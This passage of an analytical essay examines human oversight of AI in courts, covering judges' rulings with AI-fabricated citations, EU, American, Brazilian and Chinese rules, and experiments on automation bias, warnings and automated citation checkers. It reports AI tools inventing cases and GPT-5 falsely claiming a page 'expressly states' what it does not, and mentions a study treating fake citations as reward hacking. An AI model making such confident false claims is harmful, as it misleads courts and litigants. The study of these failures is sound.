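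In all three cases, the losing side told the court about the errors. The winning side has less reason to complain about a ruling in its favour, although the Mississippi plaintiffs did cooperate in correcting theirs. The losing side must also know enough to spot an error. CorMedix's lawyers could tell that the opinion misquoted their client because they knew the allegations. Someone without a lawyer may assume that a case exists because a judge has cited it, and a defendant who loses by default may never read the ruling closely.

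Lawyers sometimes read rulings from other cases because they may affect their own arguments. Boing Boing's *Smell of AI on judge's opinion with made-up citations* (2025) reports that lawyers in a separate case also criticised the *CorMedix* opinion in July 2025, citing "pervasive and material inaccuracies". But these readers can also spread a ruling's errors. Neals wrote that he removed the opinion from public view partly so that people in future cases would not rely on it.

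The Georgia case shows how hard it can be to correct a false citation on appeal. The wife first needed the appeals court's permission to appeal. The record also contained no transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one the appeals court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. She overcame that presumption by pointing out that the two cases cited in the order did not exist. She might have found this harder if the order had misdescribed real cases instead.

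The husband's lawyer did not respond to this point in her appeal brief. Of the 15 citations in that brief, 11 were fabricated or irrelevant to her argument. The appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty on her, the most its rules allowed, and ordered a new hearing for the wife. By then, nearly three years had passed since the divorce judgment.

Judges can also face less pressure than lawyers to explain an error. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief. Wingate initially called the mistakes in his own order "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted, as Grassley pointed out. He described the clerk's use of Perplexity only after the senator's inquiry, which was not a subpoena, according to News From The States. Wingate later wrote that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm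 information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

As with lawyers' filings, nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases, or from the survey. In both federal cases, someone other than the judge used the AI tool, and Neals's intern did not disclose it. If Neals had answered such a survey that June, he could honestly have reported that he banned generative AI and knew of nobody in his chambers who used it.

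Corrections can make the errors harder to count. Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view, although lawyers had attached copies to later filings. Grassley complained that the new *CorMedix* opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote saying that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. As quoted, the footnote mentions neither AI nor the false quotations, so a researcher searching published rulings for admissions of AI errors would not find this case.

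## What the rules ask of human overseers

After withdrawing their rulings, Judges Neals and Wingate each wrote stricter procedures for their own chambers. Legislatures, court systems and bar associations have written broader rules, most of which depend on a person to check the tool's output. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that make court tools and the courts that use them, while American rules mostly place duties on whoever signs the document.

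### Five abilities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a company sells a court a tool that drafts judgments, the company is the provider and the court is the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated in July 2026, the overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

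- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A judge can disregard an AI draft by writing her own, but knowing when she should is much harder. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what she must be able to do but doesn't say what share of errors she must catch, so a provider could supply a manual, a warning and a stop button without anyone finding out how many wrong drafts she rejects.

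*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess human oversight. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but would have to give judges output known to be wrong to find out whether they use it at the right moments. The European Data Protection Supervisor has published a checklist for assessing whether human intervention can work, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), though it wrote the list for the EU's own institutions.

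Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about the bias were less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions but no more likely to notice what it had missed. Knowing about the bias may therefore help a judge catch false statements in a draft but do little to help the judge notice omissions.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making providers responsible for overseers' awareness of automation bias, because the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on every screen, but the court decides how much time a judge has for each case.

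The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a court that deploys a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time to read the file seems to count as support, but the article sets no minimum and leaves courts free to organise their own resources. The court must also monitor the system and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

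Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the logs record each recommendation, a court could compare them with its judges' decisions and calculate how often the judges override the system. To measure how often they catch its errors, the court would also have to establish the right answer in a sample of cases, which Article 26 does not require.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act does not require this for court tools. Separate confirmation matters because the pairs in Skitka's experiment monitored the aid together and did no better than students working alone.

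### Which court tools count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. *Recital 61*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, cites the risks of bias, error and opacity as the reason.

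A law firm's tools are not on this part of the list, so Article 14 does not help a lawyer with an AI-drafted brief. The entry depends on what a system is intended for, so it is less clear how it applies to a general chatbot that an intern uses without permission, as in *CorMedix*.

According to Complaix's *Annex III explained*, a listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without influencing the human assessment, or does only preparatory work. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how these exemptions would apply to courts.

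| Tool | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or their reasoning | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply to it | High-risk |
| Searches a public case-law database and summarises decisions | Exempt: narrow procedural task |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt: improves completed human work |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered |
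| Transcribes hearings | Not covered |

A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules that each look harmless. If a system groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and then suggests text for the judgment, the Commission would assess those functions together.

The Commission classifies tools by how close they come to the decision. This is sensible for drafting tools, but a tool that only prepares the material can also lead a judge into error. If a chronology leaves out the letter showing that a debtor paid in March, the judge may reason correctly from it and still give judgment for the wrong side, and the omission would be hard to notice. The Commission acknowledges that errors in transcripts may affect fundamental rights, yet it places transcription outside the entry because the tool doesn't analyse anything. Based on the Commission's examples, a tool that only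 builds chronologies would not have to meet Article 14. The Commission might decide differently about a tool that summarises a transcript or selects its key arguments.

The exemption for checking a finished draft is easier to defend. The judge has already formed her own view, so the tool is less likely to anchor her, and it looks for things she has left out. The exemption applies only if the tool does not suggest how she should answer a factual question.

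These examples could still change. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance services, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

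The duties don't apply to this group of systems until 2 December 2027, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by 16 months (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*; Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). There is therefore no evidence yet of how Articles 14 and 26 work in a court.

### American duties to understand, verify and sign

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, is the main national guidance for lawyers who use generative AI. As Williams describes it, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

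Such a basis takes more testing than a busy lawyer is likely to do. If a tool makes an error in a share p of its summaries, and errors are independent, the chance that n summaries contain none is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose the tool errs in 10% of summaries and she tests it on 20. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so an unreliable tool could pass. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 correct summaries in a row. She would also have to notice every error during the test, and her ability to do that is in doubt. Williams adds that a tool may do well on short documents but not on long ones, or on one state's law but not on another's.

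The opinion also lets lawyers draw on the expertise of others. Williams objects that specialists have no settled body of evidence either. An outside expert could still warn a lawyer that a tool omits cases from the state's lower courts, even without knowing how often.

Supervisors have separate duties under Rule 5.1 of the association's model rules of conduct. Partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other complies. She is also responsible for a violation if she orders or knowingly ratifies it, or if she learns of it in time to limit the damage and does nothing.

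A partner therefore doesn't have to read every case that an associate cites. But if several partners work on a brief and none arranges for anyone to read the cited cases, as apparently happened in the Illinois case that cost a firm and a partner $59,500, the firm will struggle to show reasonable efforts. It is harder to say how much supervision an AI-assisted draft needs. According to Williams, one bar association advises lawyers to adjust their supervision of chatbots to the "likelihood that ethical problems may arise", which again requires them to estimate a likelihood that nobody has measured.

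New York's courts adopted a more specific rule, Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026 and contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who uses AI for a filing must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, "carefully review" the text, and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the filing certifies that this review was done. A separate rule on signatures applies in every New York courtroom, even if the judge has not adopted the model rule.

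This duty is realistic for fabricated citations, because a lawyer can look up every case. It is much vaguer about real cases that a brief misdescribes or controlling cases that it omits, which seem to fall only under the general duty of careful review. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5 comes closer to addressing omissions by advising lawyers to supplement AI research with human research. This could turn up a case that the tool missed, but it also uses some of the time that the tool saved.

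Judges can rarely tell whether a certified review took place. One New York judge concluded that the only evidence available to courts is of process, such as draft histories, metadata and prompt logs. In another New York case, the court treated the prompts a litigant had typed as work done to prepare for trial, which has conditional protection, so an opponent may not be able to see them. A false certificate will therefore usually be discovered only if someone notices an error in the filing.

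A 2025 interim policy for New York's judges and court staff describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce incorrect or fabricated citations and analysis. A lawyer may use ChatGPT to research a brief, but the clerk who checks that brief should not use it for legal research. Court staff who follow the policy don't have to catch a chatbot's errors, but some people will ignore such rules, as the intern in *CorMedix* did.

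The policy also requires AI training for the entire workforce, and the court system keeps the prompts of judges and staff as records that it can audit. Its technology division approves tools, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, and a clerk could easily take it to mean that the product suits a particular task. The court system's advisory committee adds that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate the AI's output.

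### Court-run tools in Brazil and China

Brazilian courts build many of their own tools, so the same institution often designs a system, governs it and employs the people who oversee it. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes one called ASSIS, which judges in Rio de Janeiro can use to generate draft decisions based on the case file and existing case law. The article gives a favourable account of Brazil's current rules, but Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, served on the working group behind them.

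Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice issued in March 2025, requires a person to review AI-generated text before it enters a judicial decision and forbids judges to base a ruling solely on AI output. Judges may use generative AI to summarise documents or help with drafting, but may not ask it what they should decide. Courts must audit high-risk systems periodically, document them from development to retirement, and register all AI tools on a national platform. The system of risk levels resembles the EU's, but Brazil's rules already apply.

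The line between drafting and deciding may be hard to keep in practice. If a judge requests a draft before choosing the outcome, the draft may propose one. That proposal may anchor her decision even though she didn't ask the tool how to decide.

Brazil has also restricted risk scores. Its 2020 resolution prohibited AI in criminal sentencing and risk assessment, partly in response to the American debate over such tools. The 2025 resolution prohibits systems that predict crime or reoffending from personality traits or behavioural profiling. A ban removes the need for oversight, but it also denies defendants the benefit of any tool that would have done better than the judge.

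VICTOR, an older system at Brazil's Supreme Court, flagged appeals that might involve one of 28 recurring constitutional themes and returned "inconclusive" when it was uncertain. A civil servant made the final determination in every case. The "inconclusive" label directed that person's attention to the cases where the tool was least reliable, which a fluent draft seldom does. The label didn't help when VICTOR classified an appeal wrongly with high confidence.

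China's courts, like Brazil's, have adopted AI to cope with heavy caseloads. Since 1978, the number of cases has grown about thirtyfold, while the number of judges has grown only about threefold. One national system, Same Type Case Reference, finds and analyses similar cases and drafts judgments. In a 2022 opinion on judicial AI, China's Supreme People's Court stated that AI may only assist judges and may not decide cases in their place.

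On paper, that leaves the Chinese judge as free as the Brazilian one. But Ferrari and colleagues note that automated systems make it easier to monitor judges and standardise their approaches. A judge may hesitate to depart from similar cases if she knows her superiors can see it, even if she is confident that her case is different.

A duty to give reasons only for departing from an AI tool's recommendation would add to the pressure on judges to accept it, because overriding it would take more work. The duty might stop some careless overrides, but it would also discourage judges from correcting errors, and the court's records would show only that they agreed with the tool more often. Ferrari and colleagues mention no such duty in their account of Brazil's resolution, which instead requires AI output to be explainable, verifiable and open to challenge.

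### What overseers would have to know

The rules differ in what they expect a person to know and do.

| Rule | Overseer | Expected knowledge | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the court assigns | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | Monitor, interpret, override or stop the system |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer | The tool's capabilities and limits | Verify according to tool and task |
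| New York's model rule | Anyone who files | The tool's capabilities and limits | Review carefully and exclude fabricated material |
| New York's interim policy | Judges and court staff | What their mandatory training covers | Avoid general-purpose tools for legal research and writing |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Judges | Algorithmic bias, data protection and the limits of automation, through training | Review AI text and decide the case themselves |

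The first three rows require knowledge that hardly anyone has. Williams read all of New York's AI rules and guidance and found repeated calls for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates for particular tasks. The state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable. One of its committees questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work, but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy.

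In Williams's account, New York's institutions have filled the gap with procedures such as written policies, training, checklists and small private trials. A checklist is easy to audit, but the audit shows only that somebody completed it. Measuring reliability also falls to people with little means to do it. The guidance for legal aid organisations is to track their own error rates, and in *Matter of Weber* (2024) a New York judge improvised tests of an AI tool while deciding the case.

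Williams is right that lawyers lack this evidence, but they need to know a tool's error rate only if they intend to check less than everything. If a lawyer reads every case her brief cites, it doesn't matter to the court whether the tool invents one citation in ten or one in a thousand. Requiring that check can therefore deal with fabricated citations, and rule-makers have good reason to insist on it. Williams's criticism is much stronger for omissions and for a summary of a 500-page file, which nobody will check in full.

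Judges face a different limit as overseers because they see one case at a time. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) considers what would happen if European courts relied on judges to oversee the high-risk systems they use. After examining judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, she concludes that the task is too big for them alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues that judges may lack full control over such systems, and proposes dedicated oversight bodies.

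A single defendant's outcome can't show that a risk score was inaccurate, but a court can check the scores by pooling cases from all its judges. The court still needs the individual judge, because only she has heard the defendant. An oversight body would have to be careful to evaluate the tool and not the judges, or it could create the same pressure to conform that monitoring may create in China.

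Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Yiling Chen, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty tools without fixing them. Such policies are common. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, citing Green's work, lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among countries with requirements similar to the EU's but less specific.

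Green's claim about human ability is too broad, given later evidence. The judge in Dane County imposed less needless cash bail than the county would have by following every recommendation, and the students in Los Angeles caught most of the AI assistant's errors. But neither result came from a rule that only told people to be careful, and both depended on the particular tool and task. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends this as a way to improve the AI Act. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed, though few agencies could meet it today.

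### Responsibility without control

A signature duty can be useful even if it makes nobody better at finding errors. Williams observes that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for the text, whatever the tool produced, but does not claim that her reliance on the tool was appropriate. The client, the opponent and the court then know whom to hold to account, and the prospect of sanctions gives the lawyer a reason to check it.

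Courts could sanction lawyers for AI errors before anyone wrote rules about AI. The judge in *Mata* did so in 2023, a year before Formal Opinion 512 and three years before Part 161. The newer rules mainly add notice, since a lawyer who has certified that she understands a tool's limitations can hardly claim she didn't know it could invent cases.

The objection comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents in aviation and nuclear power. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator can be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

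Whether this describes a signature duty depends on how much the signer could have done. A clerk had warned the lawyer in *Brooks* about fabricated quotations, and he could have looked each of them up. Blaming him is fair because he had the means to prevent the error and either had the time or could have asked for more. An associate whose firm has halved the hours for a brief because "AI does the research" is less able to prevent errors. So is a self-represented litigant who signs the same certificate as a lawyer but can't tell whether a case is described correctly.

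If court staff reviewing default judgments have four minutes for a 55-page file and accept an AI assistant's wrong recommendation, the record will show that a person reviewed the case, but not the decision to allow only four minutes. Similarly, if a judge relies on a score whose formula the vendor keeps secret, the record will show that a judge reviewed the case, but not that the vendor withheld the formula.

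Signature duties also place no obligation on the vendor. A company that advertises "hallucination-free" citations loses nothing when a court fines a lawyer who believed the claim, unless the lawyer or the client sues. The AI Act answers part of Elish's objection by giving duties to providers and deployers as well as relying on an overseer. But Gultekin-Várkonyi warns that without effective means of scrutiny, the Act's guarantees of human oversight may remain largely formal. An overseer who can stop the system but has no time to read its output would then be a crumple zone, conveniently taking the blame for the system's errors.

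### Why the public may not reward careful review

Green's second claim, that human oversight lends legitimacy to faulty tools, now has experimental support. People tend to consider a machine's decision less fair than the same kind of decision by a judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human reviewer would close this gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision.

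Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap in perceived fairness, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives but only narrowed among Black liberals, who still saw the reviewed decisions as somewhat less fair than purely human ones.

In an earlier study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, which Ferrari and colleagues cite, Black participants rated AI-assisted judging higher for legitimacy and procedural justice than White and Hispanic participants did. This result is compatible with the previous finding, which compares procedures rather than groups of people. A group can rate AI-assisted judging more highly than other groups do and still prefer a judge who works without it. Chen and colleagues' exception also concerns Black liberals in particular, so neither study supports a simple claim about what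 Black Americans think of AI in court.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Such oversight could save a court staff time. In Los Angeles, reviewing 30,000 default judgment requests a year takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each, and would take 7,000 hours at the 14 minutes that law students needed for the audit. If people consider both kinds of review equally fair, the extra 5,000 hours would not gain the court any public trust, although the longer review would probably stop more bad claims.

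The public can't easily correct this, because careful and careless reviews both end with a person's signature and look the same from outside. A defendant learns that the review was poor only if he finds the error himself, and most defendants in these debt cases never respond to the lawsuit. *Better together* points out that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to *meaningful* human intervention in automated decisions, so a litigant could in principle challenge a review that was only nominal. To do so, he would need evidence of how the reviewer worked, which the court holds.

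The participants may reasonably have cared less about how hard the reviewer worked than about having a person answerable for the decision, which is also the purpose of a signature duty. They were also judging other people's cases. Someone who lost wages because of a four-minute review might care much more about how the reviewer spent those minutes, and a well-publicised failure could change everyone else's view. Until then, a court's reputation is unlikely to suffer if it doesn't invest in careful review, so its reason for doing so has to be accuracy.

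## Ways to design oversight, and the evidence for each

Rules on legal AI mostly require people to review its output carefully but don't specify how. Firms and judges' chambers can choose among several methods, each of which targets a different cause of missed errors. Most take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Linking each claim to its source

A lawyer is more likely to check a claim if she can open the passage behind it with one click, because checking then takes less effort. In a firm, the drafting tool would link each sentence to its supporting passage, and the associate would read that passage before keeping the sentence.

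The link has to open the source's own text, because an AI tool's description of a source can also be wrong. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, changed the page numbers in real legal citations and asked AI models whether the cited page still supported the text. GPT-5 wrongly approved many of the altered citations. In about two-thirds of those errors, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. For example, GPT-5 wrote that one page explicitly stated the rule that courts must read statements in context, when the page was about competition among Atlantic City casinos.

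The closest support for links on their own is the experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which highlights in the original complaint saved students time. The default-judgment trial in Los Angeles did not test links separately. The main drawback of links is the time people spend reading the passages. Links don't help with omissions, because a case the draft leaves out has no sentence to link from.

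### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An AI tool's answer can anchor a reviewer who has no view of her own. To prevent this, an associate could write down her expected answer to a legal question before she opens the tool, and a judge could note a provisional bail decision before looking at the risk score. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that interrupt quick acceptance in this way.

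*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs. The researchers analysed the choices of 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make a choice before seeing the suggestion, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

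| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | no suggestion given | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy unchanged. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The designs seem to have reduced over-reliance partly by increasing under-reliance. People without AI still did best on the meals that the AI got wrong. The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer having people decide first over having them wait briefly.

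In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people used an AI tool to write answers to questions about workplace benefits. The researchers tested three designs: writing an answer first, reading the reference document first, and highlighting. The designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the AI's invented statements. People often added the AI's text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. An associate could similarly describe a holding correctly and then paste in an AI sentence that contradicts it.

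Deciding first adds little work for a judge, because she has to form a view anyway. A lawyer who wrote the whole argument first would lose most of the benefit of the tool. She could instead write half a page listing the issues, the answers she expects and the leading authority on each. She could also use this list to check the tool's draft for omissions. Users may resist, however. Ashktorab and colleagues report that participants in the meal study gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

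### Warnings and uncertainty displays

Warnings are meant to correct users' excessive trust in a tool. An office can add one to every AI answer at almost no cost, but warnings may also make people reject good advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects in an experiment with 400 online participants. Each participant answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

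One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got an argument that never stated its answer, so that they had to work it out. The researchers measured reliance only where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. They compared the groups by a ratio:

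appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. The results for the logic questions were:

| Advice | Bad advice followed | Good advice refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 1.35 |
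| With the answer left implicit | 37% | 42% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio, and it didn't raise under-reliance. The other two designs reduced over-reliance. Participants also refused more good advice with those designs, though chance could explain that increase. No design improved the ratio on the bean jars. Leaving the answer implicit there made people ignore more advice, both good and bad. The share of bad advice that moved their estimates fell from 85% to 57%, while the share of good advice they ignored rose from 9% to 33%.

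Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much each mistake costs. On the logic questions, highlighting prevented 18 mistakes per 100 pieces of bad advice and added 14 per 100 pieces of good advice. Let w be the share of bad advice among the cases where the user and the tool disagree, and let c be how many times worse it is to accept bad advice than to refuse good advice. Highlighting helps if

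w × 18 × c > (1 − w) × 14

If 10% of the advice is bad, highlighting helps overall only when missing an error is more than seven times as bad as making an unnecessary check. Filing an invented case is easily that much worse than spending a few minutes on an unnecessary check. But in a first survey of the case law that nobody else will read, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, and highlighting would then do more harm than good.

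The disclaimer's favourable result is weak evidence for adding one to a legal tool. The result held for only one of the two tasks, and each participant saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see constantly. In Skitka's flight simulator study, the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no reliable difference.

Another weakness of highlighting is that it shows how predictable a word was, not whether the sentence is true. The software coloured a word strong red if GPT-4o had given it a probability below about 37%. Users' own confidence is no better a guide. On the logic questions, participants gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or refused the advice than when they chose correctly.

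### A second reader who works from the sources

When two people review the same draft, each may leave the checking to the other, and the fluent text can mislead them both. A firm can reduce both risks by starting the second reader with a list of the cited pages and the legal question each one concerns, without the draft or the first reader's notes. She summarizes each page in a line before comparing her summaries with the draft.

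The argument for having reviewers work separately rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Skitka found no benefit from having two people monitor the same aid together, but she did not test pairs who worked apart. Judge Wingate's new rule is closer to working apart, since a second clerk reviews each draft independently.

Even experts who read the source can disagree about whether it supports a claim. Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge 23 citations from court opinions and 23 from briefs, some of them altered. Their answers matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some mismatches may not be the analysts' mistakes, because an altered citation can still support the text by chance.

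If a reader needs eight minutes per citation, a brief with 30 citations takes four hours. She can save time by reading only the citations that support a legal rule. These made up about 70% of the citations in Verma's data, and the rest mostly recorded a case's history or gave background. At that rate, she would read about 21 citations in a little under three hours.

### Automated citation checkers

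Software can also check citations for errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a benchmark to measure how many citation errors such software finds. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of holdings written by language models, of which only 42 were correct. The full set has 4,499 citations, about a quarter of them with errors.

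They tested five models on 390 of these excerpts. Each worked as an agent that could choose its next step, such as looking up a citation, opening an opinion, searching its text or searching the web. It tracked which items it had found correct, found wrong or not yet settled, and had to finish within 30 steps. The researchers also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, with Claude Opus 4.8.

| Checker | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | False alarms per 100 errors |
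|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58% | 37% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84% | 41% | about 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% | about 20 |

GPT-5, run as an agent, found the largest share of the errors, but most of the passages it flagged contained no error. Claude Code's flags were much more reliable, but it missed more than a third of the errors. If the benchmark's rates held for a brief with 30 citations, three of them wrong, GPT-5 would find two or three of the errors and raise about 11 false alarms. Claude Code would find about two and raise about two false alarms.

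Recall depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% | 100% |
| Name and reference that belong to different cases | 100% | 100% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95% | 79% |
| Misdescribed content, such as a holding | 83% | 60% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 19% |

Checkers can find invented cases reliably, but the best one still missed about one in six misdescriptions. Claude Code found 94% of the nonexistent cases and 66% of the misdescriptions. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, partly because a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

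Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database that the agents searched. It had no match for about a tenth of the citations in the original briefs. Gemini flagged 66% of the 132 correct citations in the test excerpts that had no match, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) labels citations that CourtListener can't match "unverifiable" rather than "fabricated". An office should do the same, then look for the case in a paid database. Self-represented litigants often can't afford one. In Canada, where a free national database covers most recent decisions, a tribunal could reasonably expect these litigants to run a simple search.

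Verma ran a narrower test, giving each model the cited page and asking whether it supported the text that cited it. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he changed only the page number, they caught 52% to 83% of the errors in briefs and 37% to 61% in court opinions. The wrong page often discussed the same dispute, and the models tended to treat a shared topic as support.

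A stricter instruction to check the page raised the share of wrong page citations that GPT-5 caught in briefs from 77% to 91%, but it also raised the share of correct citations it flagged from 14% to 23%. Warnings can likewise make people more suspicious of both good and bad advice. For quotations, a plain text search would have helped and used less computing, because the quoted words were missing from the page in 92% of the cases where GPT-5 approved a wrong page.

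Checkers also take many steps. GPT-5 averaged 15 per excerpt, and the typical excerpt had two citations, so a brief with 30 might need more than 200. Running out of steps explained 37% of the errors it missed. An office would therefore do better to submit a long brief in small pieces. Checking may be worth the expense even for drafts written without AI, because the agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

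Neither study tested lawyers using a checker, so we don't know whether it may make them less careful. Suppose a lawyer who reads the sources catches 80% of misdescribed holdings. If she stops reading because software that catches 66% has approved the brief, more errors will reach the court. She should finish her own check before investigating whatever the software flags.

### Planting errors and sampling finished work

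An office can measure its catch rate by planting errors in a draft, because it usually doesn't know how many errors its drafts already contain. A colleague who takes no part in the review adds wrong citations, keeps a list of them, and afterwards counts how many the reviewer found. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since people pay less attention when failures are rare.

The result gives a rough estimate of the real errors still in the draft:

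errors remaining = real errors found × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

Suppose a reviewer finds eight of ten planted errors, along with four real ones. Her catch rate is 80%, so about one real error probably remains. Ten planted errors are too few to measure the rate precisely, and her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she finds 80 of 100 planted errors over several months, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

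Researchers routinely plant errors in experiments, but the case for doing it in a working office rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or they will give a misleading estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. A reviewer who finds every invented case may still miss misdescribed holdings. To test for omissions, a colleague can remove a leading authority from a finished brief and see whether anyone notices. Old briefs are safer to use because someone could accidentally file a planted error. A court shouldn't plant errors in a live ruling.

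To measure the errors that get past review, a firm could choose some filed briefs at random every few months and have someone outside the case research each argument again. This second look can reveal omissions as well as false statements. It comes too late to keep errors out of those briefs, but the firm can still correct the record and change its procedure.

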